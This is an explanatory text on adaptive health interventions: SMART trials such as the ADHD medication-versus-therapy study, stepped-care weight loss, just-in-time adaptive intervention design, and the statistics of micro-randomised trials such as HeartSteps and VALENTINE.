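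Weighting is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one decision rule from data collected under another. The trial assigned treatments by coin toss, and its data can also be used to evaluate regimes nobody had thought of when it began. To evaluate "add coaching below 5,000 steps", an analyst keeps the responders, the non-responders below 5,000 steps who got coaching, and the non-responders above 5,000 who did not, and applies the same weights.

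Value search repeats this for every cutoff in a range and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Researchers can restrict the search to rules that staff could use. They can also change the outcome, for example to whether someone reaches 90 minutes a week. But Linn, Laber and Stefanski (2018), in *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles*, show that in many simple cases the usual version of Q-learning for yes-or-no outcomes recommends the same regime whatever the target, even though the best regime changes drastically with the target.

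The main weakness of value search is that its estimates are noisy. In Wang and Tom's simulation, the estimate of the first cutoff had a standard deviation of 79 cells with weighting, compared with about 9 with A-learning. An augmented version of the weighted method, which is doubly robust, uses an outcome model to recover some information from people who departed from the regime. It reduced the standard deviation from 79 to 61. But in a second simulation, with three decisions and at least six numbers to search over, even the augmented version was unreliable.

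The noise grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a trial randomised 400 people between two options at each of five decision points, only 12 or 13 would be expected to follow any particular regime throughout. With ten decision points, probably nobody would. More options make this worse, so estimating the value of a whole regime by weighting is practical only with few decisions and few options. Trials that randomise people several times a day usually estimate something more modest than the value of a whole regime.

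### When two options are nearly equal

All three methods pick whichever option looks best, which makes it hard to put a margin of error on their results. Suppose that adding text messages after coaching has no effect, so that both groups of 40 non-responders would average 45 minutes in the long run, and that individual results within each group have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. In any one trial, chance will put one group ahead. The higher of the two averages will be too high by 3.6 minutes on average, and the estimated value of starting with coaching will be too high by 1.4 minutes.

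This would not happen if one option were far better than the other, because the estimates would almost never rank them wrongly. The size of the error therefore depends on how close the options are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. A larger sample reduces the error, but it reduces the ordinary margin of error at the same rate, so the usual confidence intervals remain wrong. Statisticians call such estimators nonregular. The problem matters most when the contrast between options is close to zero for many people, as it may well be in behavioural support, where many options are variations on the same advice.

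One remedy is to shrink small contrasts towards zero before picking the best option. Another is interactive Q-learning, which models the average outcome and the distribution of the contrast separately and takes the maximum only at the end. According to Linn and colleagues, this reduces the problem.

Sampling error is also a problem. With the same standard deviation, the estimate of the 4-minute advantage of starting with text messages has a standard error of 5.6 minutes in the 400-person trial. The worse regime would appear better in about one in four such trials.

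### Medication or behavioural therapy first

Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016), in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*, used a SMART to test whether children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder should start with medication or behavioural therapy, which professionals had disagreed about for years. They randomised 152 children aged 5 to 12 and treated them for a school year. One group started with a low dose of a stimulant. In the other, parents had eight group training sessions, and teachers sent home a daily report card that parents used to reward the child.

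After eight weeks, and monthly from then on, the team checked whether each child needed more help. Two clinicians who did not know the child's first treatment had to agree that more help was needed. The team then randomised those children again, either to a more intensive version of their first treatment or to have the other treatment added.

Medication was the better first treatment when judged by early response. At school, 47% of the children who began with it needed more treatment during the year, compared with 67% of those who began with behavioural therapy. But by the end of the year, the behavioural group was breaking 8.4 classroom rules an hour and the medication group 12.6, the same kind of reversal as in the walking example. The analysis covers the 146 children who completed the study and uses the same weights of 2 and 4 for the embedded regimes.

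| Start with | If that is not enough | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural therapy | Intensify it | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioural therapy | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication | Increase the dose | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioural therapy | 14.3 | 5.5 |

The two regimes that combine the treatments differ only in their order, but their results differ widely. Pelham and colleagues think this is because parents did not turn up for training when it came second. Among families who began with behavioural therapy, 69% attended enough of the training, compared with 11% of those offered it after medication. In the later group, 60% attended no sessions. The comparison is not quite fair, because families were offered training later only if their children were still struggling, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

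It is less clear which regime is best. Pelham and colleagues choose behavioural therapy followed by medication, which did best on most measures. On classroom rule violations, their primary outcome, intensifying behavioural therapy did better (p = 0.054). Parents' and teachers' ratings of ADHD symptoms did not differ significantly between regimes. The trial therefore gives good evidence for starting with behavioural therapy, at least for behaviour in class, and much weaker evidence about what to do next. The team chose the sample size to detect differences between the two starting treatments. A later review, *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, adds that starting with behavioural therapy also cost less over the school year.

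These results also measure the effect of offering treatment. When the second randomisation assigned medication to children who had started with behavioural therapy, 21% of the parents declined it. A school or clinic that adopted the regime would face refusals too, so the effect of the offer is arguably the right thing to measure, but it is not the effect of the drug on children who take it.

### Stepped care for weight loss

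Stepped care starts everyone on an inexpensive treatment and adds more for people who need it. In *An Adaptive Behavioral Intervention for Weight Loss Management*, Spring, Pfammatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether starting this way does any harm. They randomised 400 adults with excess weight to three months of either a wireless feedback system (an app, a Wi-Fi scale and a Fitbit activity tracker) or the same system plus telephone coaching.

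Northwestern University's *Tech Can't Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment* (2024) describes a trial that used weight loss as the tailoring variable. The team checked weight after two, four and eight weeks, and stepped up treatment the first time someone had lost less than half a pound (about 0.2 kg) a week. The team then randomised these people again, to either a modest step-up of supportive messages on their phones or a vigorous one that also included coaching or meal replacements.

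After six months, people who started with the technology alone had lost 2.8 kg on average, and those who started with coaching as well had lost 4.8 kg. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the cheaper start if it was at most 2.5 kg worse. The 2.0 kg difference was within that margin, but its confidence interval extended to 2.9 kg, so they could not conclude that the cheaper start was good enough. Among the non-responders, the vigorous step-up led to no detectable extra weight loss.

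In the walking example, starting with the cheaper treatment is better because adding coaching later helps so much. In this trial, stepping up treatment did not make up for the weaker start, even though the team intervened as early as week two. The comparison of 2.8 with 4.8 kg averages over both kinds of step-up, so it doesn't give the value of any one embedded regime. Still, people lost less weight on average when they started with the cheaper treatment and got more help only if it failed. A health service would have to set that difference against the price of coaching everyone.

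### Estimates from health records

Records are cheaper than a SMART. They can cover far more people, including people who would never join a trial, and may follow them for many years. The same three methods apply to records, but analysts have to estimate the treatment probabilities and assume sequential randomisation.

In the earlier example, staff coach 90% of the 60 non-responders with sore knees and 10% of the 60 without. If staff recorded who had sore knees, weighting gives the correct average. The 54 coached people with sore knees average 50 minutes and each get a weight of 1/0.9, the 6 coached people without sore knees average 70 minutes and each get a weight of 10, and the weighted average is 60 minutes. If staff did not record this, every coached person appears to have had the same 50% chance of being coached, and the estimate is again 52 minutes.

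The correct estimate is also fragile because it depends on six people who each count as ten. If one of them walked an hour more per week, the regime's estimated value would rise by 3 minutes, most of the difference between the two ways of starting. In the SMART, the same change in one coached non-responder would raise it by 0.6 minutes.

Not every comparison made from a trial's data is randomised. STAR*D, a large trial for people whose depression did not improve on a first drug, randomised patients among several next treatments but let them say whether they preferred to switch treatment or add to it. Schulte and colleagues, and Wang and Tom, use its data to compare switching with adding. Since patients' preferences influenced which they got, that comparison needs the same untestable assumption as one made from ordinary records.

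Dropout causes a similar problem in any SMART, because randomization can make the groups alike at the start but doesn't prevent people from leaving. In the ADHD trial, three of the six families who left did so because they did not want medication.

### Does anyone check the answer?

A common objection to this field is that researchers publish an estimated optimal regime, often to demonstrate a new method, and then nobody tests it in a new trial. A new trial matters because researchers select the regime with the highest estimated value in noisy data. That estimate tends to be too high, more so if the search covered many cutoffs, and another regime may be better.

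One reply is that such regimes are only meant as candidates. Linn and colleagues describe regression-based methods as useful for discovering strategies "for further evaluation in later trials". That is a reasonable use, but the objection still applies to any regime that is never tested in a trial.

If researchers specify the comparison in advance, a SMART is already a randomised test of its embedded regimes, and it needs replication only as much as any other trial does. The evidence for behavioural therapy as the better first treatment for ADHD comes from such a comparison. A cutoff of 5,000 steps found by searching a trial's data has not been tested this way, and a cutoff from health records has even weaker support.

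Confirming a small gain is also expensive. A new trial that assigned people directly to one of the two regimes in the walking example would need about 4,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-minute advantage. Few funders would pay for that, and with a difference so small, they might sensibly choose the cheaper regime instead.

Some follow-up trials do take place. Ishmam, Turoff and colleagues describe SMARTer, a trial led by Spring that compares an adaptive, technology-supported programme with the Diabetes Prevention Program, an established American lifestyle programme. It tests whether the adaptive programme can achieve weight loss that is not meaningfully worse, at a lower cost. A good result would justify using the programme but would not show that its rules are the best, because everyone in the adaptive group follows the same rules.

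## Just-in-time adaptive interventions as a design framework, 2004 to 2026

In 2004, Linda Collins, Susan Murphy and Karen Bierman introduced prevention researchers to adaptive interventions, using the terms "tailoring variable" and "decision rule". Programmes of that period, such as Fast Track, decided what support to give each family about twice a year. Mobile phones later allowed programmes to make such decisions several times a day and to reach people wherever they were.

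The first phone programmes adapted very little. *User Centered Just in Time*, a set of university slides on early systems, describes txt2stop, which sent smokers five messages a day for five weeks and then three a week for 26 weeks. Smokers could also text "crave" for advice on managing a craving, but this helped only if they noticed the craving and thought of the phone. Another early system, Mobile Therapy, asked people about their mood at random times and then offered brief exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Such systems could interrupt people up to six times a day and rarely took account of what they were doing.

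Sensors made some of the questions unnecessary, since a phone or wristband can count steps. They also allowed far more decision points. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found 11 interventions with a decision point every minute and 21 more that seemed to use similarly short intervals without stating them.

### Six components

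Nahum-Shani and colleagues set out a framework for designing such systems in *Building health behavior models to guide the development of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2015) and developed it further in 2018. A designer has to specify six components. The table lists them for MARS, a smoking study that *Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses as its example, and for the walking programme's app.

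| Component | MARS | Walking programme |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | Active minutes per week at the end of the programme |
| Proximal outcome | Use of self-regulation strategies in the past hour | Steps in the 30 minutes after a decision point |
| Decision points | Every two hours while awake | Five fixed times a day |
| Intervention options | Suggest an easy strategy, suggest a more demanding one, or do nothing | Suggest a ten-minute walk, or do nothing |
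| Tailoring variables | Self-reported stress | Recent steps, driving, earlier prompts |
| Decision rule | If-then statements that link stress to an option | The rule below |

The framework makes designers write down assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. One assumption in the MARS design is that people who use self-regulation strategies more often will find it easier to stop smoking.

### One rule and three moments

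A complete rule for the walking app could look like this:

- IF the person took fewer than 250 steps in the past hour
- AND has taken fewer than 7,000 steps so far today
- AND the phone does not detect driving
- AND the app has sent fewer than two prompts today
- AND it has sent none in the past three hours
- THEN suggest a ten-minute walk
- OTHERWISE do nothing.

Here is how it works at three decision points in one participant's day.

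| | 12:30 | 17:30 | 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the past hour | 120 | 180 | 1,900 |
| Steps so far today | 2,100 | 3,400 | 5,600 |
| Driving | No | Yes | No |
| Prompts already sent today | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours since the last prompt | – | 5 | 7.5 |
| What the app does | Suggests a walk | Nothing | Nothing |

At 12:30 she has been at her desk all morning and meets every condition for a suggestion. At 17:30 she has been sitting again, but she is driving home. At 20:00 she has just come back from a walk and doesn't need a suggestion.

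Anyone can read this rule and work out why the app sent or withheld a prompt. But the rule is crude. Taking 251 steps in the past hour instead of 249 is enough to stop a prompt. If the participant was in a meeting at 12:30, the app would still have sent one of her two daily prompts. If she was on a bus at 17:30, the phone might have classified the ride as driving.

### Vulnerability, receptivity and burden

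The first two conditions in the rule are about whether the person needs support. Researchers say someone is in a state of vulnerability when she is at risk of a bad outcome, and in a state of opportunity when she could make a good change. An hour at a desk can count as either. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines receptivity as being able or willing to receive and use the support. The driving condition is a very rough check of receptivity.

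Need and receptivity can conflict. A smoker with a strong craving at a party badly needs help but probably won't read a message. If the rule requires both need and receptivity, the app sends nothing at the moment the programme was designed for. If the rule requires only need, the app sends a message that will probably go unread.

One solution is to ask people before suggesting anything. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a chat program for older adults with cognitive decline that does this. If a person's first answer shows that encouragement might help, the program asks whether she feels able and willing to do an activity later that day. Only if she agrees does it suggest one, such as a 30-minute walk, and in the evening it asks whether she did it. This avoids pestering people, but those who say no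 get no suggestion, even though some of them may need one most.

Answering questions also takes people's time. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, tested prompts that encouraged people waiting for psychotherapy to contact friends and family. Over 18 days, 25 participants completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 prompts, an average of about six surveys and less than one prompt per person per day. Sensors could replace some of these surveys, but a step counter can't measure whether someone feels they need company.

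Burden is the time and effort a programme takes from its participants, and the annoyance it causes them. Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated, and it can occur even when the prompts never bothered anyone. Sending fewer prompts may help with both, whereas changing the wording mainly helps with habituation. Nahum-Shani and colleagues make minimal disruption an explicit aim of a JITAI because its messages compete with everything else in a person's day.

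Both problems mean that a prompt can do more harm than good. Suppose a mid-morning prompt adds 50 steps in the next half hour. An evening prompt adds 200 steps if it is the first of the day, but only 120 if it is the second. An app that counts only the steps in the half hour after each prompt sends both and gains 170 steps, while one that sends only the evening prompt gains 200. The morning prompt is worth sending only if it adds more than the 80 steps by which it reduces the evening prompt's effect.

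This is backward induction over a single day. It requires an estimate of those 80 steps, which designers rarely have, so they set a daily limit instead. In this example, a limit of two prompts would not help, because the app would still send both.

### Thresholds chosen by experts

Nahum-Shani and colleagues kept the basic structure of a dynamic treatment regime, but their framework has no step for calculating a regime's value, so it cannot identify an optimal regime. In Murphy's theory, researchers specify the outcome and the class of rules, then derive the cutoff through analysis, whereas the designer of a JITAI usually chooses the cutoff.

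This lets a team build a JITAI before it has any data. The team does not need positivity or sequential randomisation, because it isn't estimating anything. However, the procedure does not show whether 250 steps is a better threshold than 400.

Most existing JITAIs work this way. In *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 interventions for people aged 10 to 25: 24 for substance use, 23 for mental health and 14 for physical health. The interventions typically responded when a symptom or behaviour crossed a preset level, and they relied mostly on self-reported data. One recent exception used a machine-learning model to predict when people would overuse their phones, and another used a language model to write the messages.

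Findings are similar for physical activity in adults. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 37 studies and classed the rules in 19 as simple. Of these, 13 used thresholds or other if-then rules and 6 adjusted people's goals in steps. Only two studies used reinforcement learning or a similar method to revise the rule during use.

As with the SMARTer weight-loss trial, comparing a whole JITAI with usual care cannot show that its thresholds are good. A better test keeps the rest of the programme the same and changes only the adaptive part. A few of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed came close to this. Sporrel's Dutch trial compared adaptive reminders with reminders at random times and found no significant difference in walking and running. Ikegaya's pilot with 28 Japanese students used uniform criteria based on group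 averages as the comparison and also found no significant difference. But in Ismail's study of 58 office workers in Qatar, the rate of interrupting sitting was 53.2% with context-aware messages and 19.9% with static ones. Ismail did not randomise the participants, however, and the two randomised trials were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

Even a good threshold may stop working when the device or the participants change. Gazi, Gao and colleagues, in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe both changes between the first two versions of HeartSteps. The team switched to another brand of activity tracker because the original was no longer available, and the participants went from sedentary adults in Michigan to people with high blood pressure in Seattle. A cutoff of 250 steps might mean something different on the new device, and the new participants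 might respond differently to a prompt at that level.

### Trials of mental health support

von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025), in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions*, pooled 22 studies that compared phone-based support with a control group. The average effect, known as Hedges' g, was 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). If results follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with the support did better than about 56% of the control group. The studies mostly agreed with each other. The statistic I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies is due to something other than chance, was 20%.

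This effect is small, and it provides little evidence about adaptation because only 8 of the 23 studies in the review tested JITAIs. The other 15 tested ecological momentary interventions, which also support people in daily life but use simpler triggers or fixed times. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved by 0.21 and well-being barely changed (0.03), but the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers rated one study at low risk of bias, 18 as raising some concerns and four at high risk.

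von Lützow and colleagues also conclude that the benefits last for up to six months, with a follow-up effect of 0.65. That figure is much less convincing than it looks, because it compares people in the intervention groups with their own earlier scores and not with controls. People often join such studies when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. This could explain why the follow-up effect is more than four times as large as the controlled one. The nine follow-up results also varied widely, with an I² of 86%.

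### Trials of physical activity and support for young people

For physical activity, Yang and colleagues could pool step counts from only 4 of 18 randomised trials, because the others did not report enough data. People with a JITAI took 534 more steps a day on average, but the confidence interval ran from 79 fewer to 1,147 more, and I² was 85%. With so few trials and such different results, the average is a poor guide to what the next programme would achieve. Three of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, eight a moderate risk and seven a high risk.

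| Trial | What the control group had | Difference in steps per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bronas (2024) | An educational video | +1,327 |
| Dorsch (2025) | A Fitbit and a blood pressure monitor | +489 |
| Valle (2023) | A Fitbit, a scale and a website | +371 |
| Vos (2025) | An app that only counted steps | −202 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that JITAIs have smaller effects, or none, when the control group also gets a digital tool. The largest effect did come from the 39-person trial that gave its controls only a video. But in the Dorsch and Valle trials, the JITAI groups walked more than controls who also had digital tools. The evidence that a plain step counter works as well as a JITAI therefore comes mainly from the Vos trial, whose result was not statistically significant.

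Trials of moderate-to-vigorous activity look more favourable, with gains of 13 to 200 minutes a week in the three that reported complete data. The 200-minute gain came from a trial of 68 pregnant women who reported their own activity. No randomised trial with objective measurements of sitting time found a significant reduction. Yang and colleagues also saw larger effects in people with chronic diseases, but according to *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, the trials in these patients are few, small and short.

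Guan and colleagues found at least one methodological concern in every study, and did not pool the results because the studies differed too much. In one smoking trial, the intervention more than doubled the share of young people who were abstinent at six weeks. Results for alcohol were mixed, and one intervention increased the use of safer-drinking strategies without changing how much people drank. In a small study of sitting time, an initial reduction was no longer significant by the second and third weeks.

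That would fit with habituation, but the studies rarely measured whether people had tired of the prompts. The review's concern about "notification fatigue" comes mainly from the young people who helped with it, seven as co-authors and five in a discussion session. They wanted fewer interruptions and more control over the settings. These twelve people, several of them health activists, may not be typical users, but designers could easily test their suggestion of letting people choose how often the app contacts them.

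### Is behavioural theory too static?

If experts choose the thresholds, they need a theory to base them on. Spruijt-Metz and Nilsen (2014) argued in *Dynamic Models of Behavior for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions* that successful interventions would require better theories of health behaviour, in the form of computational models that researchers can test in real time.

Many theories explain why some people are more active than others. For instance, people who are confident that they can exercise tend to exercise more. This doesn't tell a designer whether a dip in one person's confidence at three in the afternoon matters, how large the dip has to be, or how long an encouraging message will help. A relationship that holds across people can even reverse within one person. People who exercise a lot have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, but each person's heart rate goes up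 during exercise.

The 2015 framework was partly a response to this problem and includes a scheme for turning static models into ones that account for time. The scheme helps designers ask the right questions, but it can't provide numbers that nobody has measured. Some designers may not have used a theory at all, as Guan and colleagues found none reported for five of their 61 interventions.

Another answer is that trials can supply what theory lacks. Guan and colleagues think the field would gain more from micro-randomised trials than from further conventional ones. Micro-randomised trials randomise each person at hundreds or thousands of decision points, and so measure the effect of a single prompt. Yang and colleagues instead want conventional trials that compare JITAIs with static digital programmes. Both kinds are needed, because a prompt might reliably produce a short walk even if the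 programme as a whole does no better than a step counter.

However, trials cannot completely replace theory. Gazi and colleagues point out that each deployment is too expensive for a team to test every design decision, and suggest trying candidate rules in simulations first. A trial also can't show whether a rule should use a variable that nobody recorded. The first version of HeartSteps did not measure how much people engaged with the app, so no analysis of that trial's data could have tested engagement as a tailoring variable. The team added this measure to the second version, partly because it better understood what influences activity.

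## Micro-randomised trials, from 2015

A conventional trial of a JITAI randomises each person once, so it cannot show whether a prompt at lunchtime had any effect. If a rule decides when to send prompts, lunchtimes with and without one already differ before any prompt arrives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. In *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed randomising whether to send a prompt at each decision point throughout a study, using HeartSteps as their example.

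### A coin toss at every decision point

At each decision point, the app checks whether the person is available, meaning that a prompt would be possible and appropriate. HeartSteps treated people as unavailable if they might be driving, had switched off suggestions, or were walking or had finished a bout of activity in the past 90 seconds. If the person is available, the app sends a prompt with a known chance, called the randomisation probability (0.6 in HeartSteps). It then records the proximal outcome, whether or not it sent a prompt. If the person is unavailable, the app sends nothing, and the analysis excludes that decision point when estimating the effect.

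The randomisation probability can depend on the person's state. A smoking study might raise the probability of a prompt at high-risk moments, which are rare, to collect enough data on them. Sequential randomisation and positivity hold by design as long as the researchers know the probability and it is never 0 or 1 for an available person.

A trial can also randomise several components at once. Every evening, HeartSteps separately randomised whether to ask the participant to plan the next day's activity.

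These trials need few people because they compare each person with themselves at other times, as well as with others. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 people would give HeartSteps an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, even if people were available only half the time. A two-group trial that measured each person once would need about 3,100 people to detect the same effect. This advantage applies only to short-term outcomes that researchers can measure repeatedly.

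The prompts can affect availability. According to Klasnja and colleagues, people who find the suggestions annoying may keep switching them off, and people who benefit may already be walking when the next decision point comes. The effect in week six is therefore an average over the people still available, who may differ from those available in week one. Klasnja and colleagues recommend estimating the effect separately over time and analysing what predicts availability.

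### The causal excursion effect

Let A_t be 1 if the app sends a prompt at decision point t and 0 if it does not. Let I_t be 1 if the person is available, and let S_t be any part of the history that researchers want to examine, such as location. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define the effect of a prompt on the proximal outcome Y_t as

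β_t(s) = E[ Y_t(A_1, …, A_u, 1) − Y_t(A_1, …, A_u, 0) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ],

where u = t − 1 is the previous decision point. The two terms are potential outcomes: the steps a person would take with a prompt now and without one, after the same earlier prompts. The name "causal excursion effect" comes from the idea that the app follows the trial's schedule up to this moment and then departs from it once.

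The trial randomised the earlier treatments A_1 to A_u, so the effect averages over whichever ones people received. Some people had a prompt two hours ago and others have had none since yesterday, in proportions that depend on the randomisation probability. Boruvka and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence is unusual, since causal effects are normally defined independently of how the study assigned treatment. They recommend always reporting the trial's treatment probabilities alongside the estimate.

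The effect also averages over everything in the history that S_t leaves out. If S_t is empty, the effect is an average over everyone available at that decision point, and if S_t includes location, there is a separate effect for each place. Finally, the effect averages over the wording of the suggestions. Qian and colleagues treat "an activity suggestion" as a compound treatment that covers all the framings and contents the app might send.

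### Weighted and centred least squares

Boruvka and colleagues also proposed the standard way to estimate this effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the walking app randomises prompts at 1,000 available decision points, half after an hour of sitting and half after an hour of moving about. It sends a prompt with probability 0.5 after sitting and 0.2 after moving.

| Past hour | Prompt | Decision points | Average steps in the next 30 minutes | Weight |
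|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | Yes | 250 | 180 | 1 |
| Sitting | No | 250 | 100 | 1 |
| Moving | Yes | 100 | 420 | 2.5 |
| Moving | No | 400 | 400 | 0.625 |

A prompt adds 80 steps when the person has been sitting and 20 when they have been moving. The two states are equally common, so the average effect is 50 steps. But a plain comparison gives 249 steps with a prompt and 285 without, which makes prompts look harmful, because the app sent most of them to people who had been sitting and who take fewer steps anyway. An ordinary regression that adjusts for sitting gives 57, because it overweights the sitting periods, where the split between prompt and no prompt was more even.

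The weights correct this by counting each decision point as the reference probability of what the app did there, divided by the actual probability. Here the reference probability is 0.5 for both options, so a prompt after moving counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 decision points. Every row of the table then counts as 250 decision points. The weighted averages are 300 steps with a prompt and 250 without, which gives the correct difference of 50. The reference probability can depend on S_t but on nothing else in the history. If the trial uses one probability throughout, as HeartSteps did, all the weights can be 1.

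The method also subtracts a rough prediction of the steps from the history, g(H), to reduce noise. For instance, steps in the previous half hour are a good guide to steps in the next. When S_t is empty, the estimate solves

Σ W × (A − p) × (Y − g(H) − (A − p) × β) = 0,

where the sum is over all available decision points, W is the weight and p is the reference probability of a prompt. Subtracting p from A is the centring. The equation closely resembles the one for A-learning, and it tolerates errors in the background prediction for the same reason.

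Suppose g(H) is badly wrong and predicts 300 steps after sitting and 50 after moving. Subtracting these predictions leaves a weighted average of 125 steps with a prompt and 75 without. The difference is still 50, because after weighting, both groups contain the same mix of sitting and moving and so have the same average error. Centring makes the equation use this difference. A − p is 0.5 when the app sent a prompt and −0.5 when it did not, so the shared error cancels. With A in place of A − p, the equation would use only the decision points with a prompt and give 125, which is the effect plus the prediction error. In this simple case, adding a constant to g(H) would work too, but centring also protects against errors that vary with the person's state.

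This protection matters because by the end of HeartSteps the history contained hundreds of variables, and nobody could have correctly modelled how they related to walking. The protection does not cover the model of the effect itself, so if researchers mistakenly assume that the effect changes by the same amount every day, their estimates for particular days can be wrong.

Boruvka and colleagues compared the methods on simulated trials with 30 people and a true effect of −0.2. In the hardest case, the effect varied strongly with a state that also influenced the randomisation probability. Weighted and centred least squares gave −0.20 on average, while an ordinary regression gave −0.10. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 78% of the simulations, and in only 57% when the regression also used a common model of the correlation between successive measurements.

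### Why a helpful prompt may not belong in the best regime

The causal excursion effect measures whether a prompt helps now, but the best regime over several months also depends on how each prompt changes the effect of later ones. In the earlier example, a mid-morning prompt added 50 steps, and an evening prompt added 200 if it was the first of the day and 120 if it was the second. If a trial sends each prompt with probability 0.6, the evening prompt's causal excursion effect is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 120 = 152 steps. If the trial had sent the morning prompt with probability 0.2 instead, the effect would be 184 steps, although the people and the message are the same.

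Real schedules can differ much more than this. Qian and colleagues compare one prompt every other day with four a day. On the heavier schedule, people may have stopped paying attention, so the effect of one more prompt could be close to zero. A trial may therefore find no effect from a good prompt because participants had already received too many.

Both prompts have positive effects in either trial, but as before, sending both gains fewer steps a day than sending only the evening one.

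Researchers can also estimate lagged effects, meaning the effect of a prompt on outcomes after later decision points. In the trial that sends the evening prompt with probability 0.6, the morning prompt reduces steps after the evening decision point by 0.6 × 80 = 48 on average, so its total effect is a gain of 50 − 48 = 2 steps. But this total depends on how often the trial sends the evening prompt. In an app that always sends it, the morning prompt would reduce later steps by 80, and its total effect would be a loss of 30 steps.

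Weighting cannot estimate the value of a whole regime with 210 decision points, although such an estimate would avoid the problem. Lin and Qian (2026) describe a more modest use of effect estimates in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*. A positive effect in some state suggests that sending prompts more often in that state than the trial's policy did would improve the proximal outcome. This is a reason to adjust the policy and test it again, but it doesn't show that the app should always send a prompt in that state.

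### The first HeartSteps trial

The HeartSteps team published its main results in 2019. The trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults, 37 of whom were in the analysis. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, or about 35 steps (p = 0.06). At that rate, three suggestions a day would add roughly 100 steps.

The effect was much larger at the start. In the reanalysis by Qian and colleagues, a suggestion increased steps by 66% on the first day and by 16% on day 21. By day 42, the estimate was a 21% decrease. This is weak evidence that suggestions had begun to reduce steps, because the analysis assumed that the effect followed a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line can fall below zero even if the true effect levels off at zero.

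The team planned the sample size assuming that the effect would start at zero and peak halfway through the study. The actual pattern was closer to the reverse, which suggests that designers could learn little about timing from theory.

Suggestions to take a short walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to stand up or stretch had no detectable effect on steps, as one might expect. Walking suggestions seemed to work better at home or at work than elsewhere (p = 0.049), but this was one of several secondary analyses in a small trial.

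The decline could be due to habituation, burden or the novelty of the first week wearing off. Because suggestions were randomised, people received more on some days than on others, so researchers can check whether a heavy day weakens the next day's effect. But they cannot tell whether fewer suggestions would have made the effect last longer, because the trial had no group on a light schedule for six weeks.

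### VALENTINE

VALENTINE tested text messages on patients in cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for people with heart disease. *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (Golbus, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 70,552 randomisations of 108 people over six months. At each of four daily times chosen by the participant, the system sent a message to their smartwatch with probability 0.25. The proximal outcome was the number of steps taken in the next 60 minutes. The team had decided beforehand to analyse data from the two types of watch separately because the watches measure activity differently.

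| Days | Apple Watch (68 people) | Fitbit (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | +10% (−1% to +20%) | +17% (+7% to +28%) |
| 31–120 | +1% (−4% to +5%) | No effect detected |
| 121–182 | +6% (0% to +11%) | No effect detected |

As in HeartSteps, the messages seem to have worked best at the start, even though people received fewer than one a day on average. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, another micro-randomised study, also found that the effect of messages on students' steps decreased over time. The later increase among Apple Watch users does not fit a simple decline, but Fitbit users did not show it.

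The 108 people were the intervention group of a larger conventional trial, so the proximal effect can be compared with a distal outcome. *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared the whole programme, including an app and messages about planning exercise, with usual rehabilitation. Both groups got a smartwatch. After six months, the groups did not differ significantly in the change in six-minute walking distance, or in daily steps.

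This is consistent with the short-term results. Participants took about 7,000 steps a day, or perhaps 440 per waking hour. Even if the 17% effect had lasted, one message a day would have added only about 75 steps. The confidence intervals for the difference in daily steps were at least 1,900 steps wide, so the trial could not have detected such a gain. The messages could have made a noticeable difference after six months only by starting a habit that continued without them, and there is no sign that they did.

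### Did the wording matter?

*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) examined which features of the VALENTINE messages were associated with more physical activity. The system had 284 messages and drew at random from those that suited the time, weather and stage of rehabilitation. About half included the person's name. Some suggested a walk, and others standing up or stretching.

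No feature had a consistent effect. Over the whole study, on both watches, messages with a name had 0.99 times the effect of messages without one, and the confidence intervals excluded an improvement of more than about 6%. Among Apple Watch users, messages about walking did slightly better than the others (ratio 1.08, p = 0.05), but among Fitbit users the ratio was 1.00.

The analysis included 64 comparisons across features, participant characteristics, watches and periods. About three would be statistically significant by chance. Five were, and all concerned participant characteristics, such as age and sex, rather than the messages.

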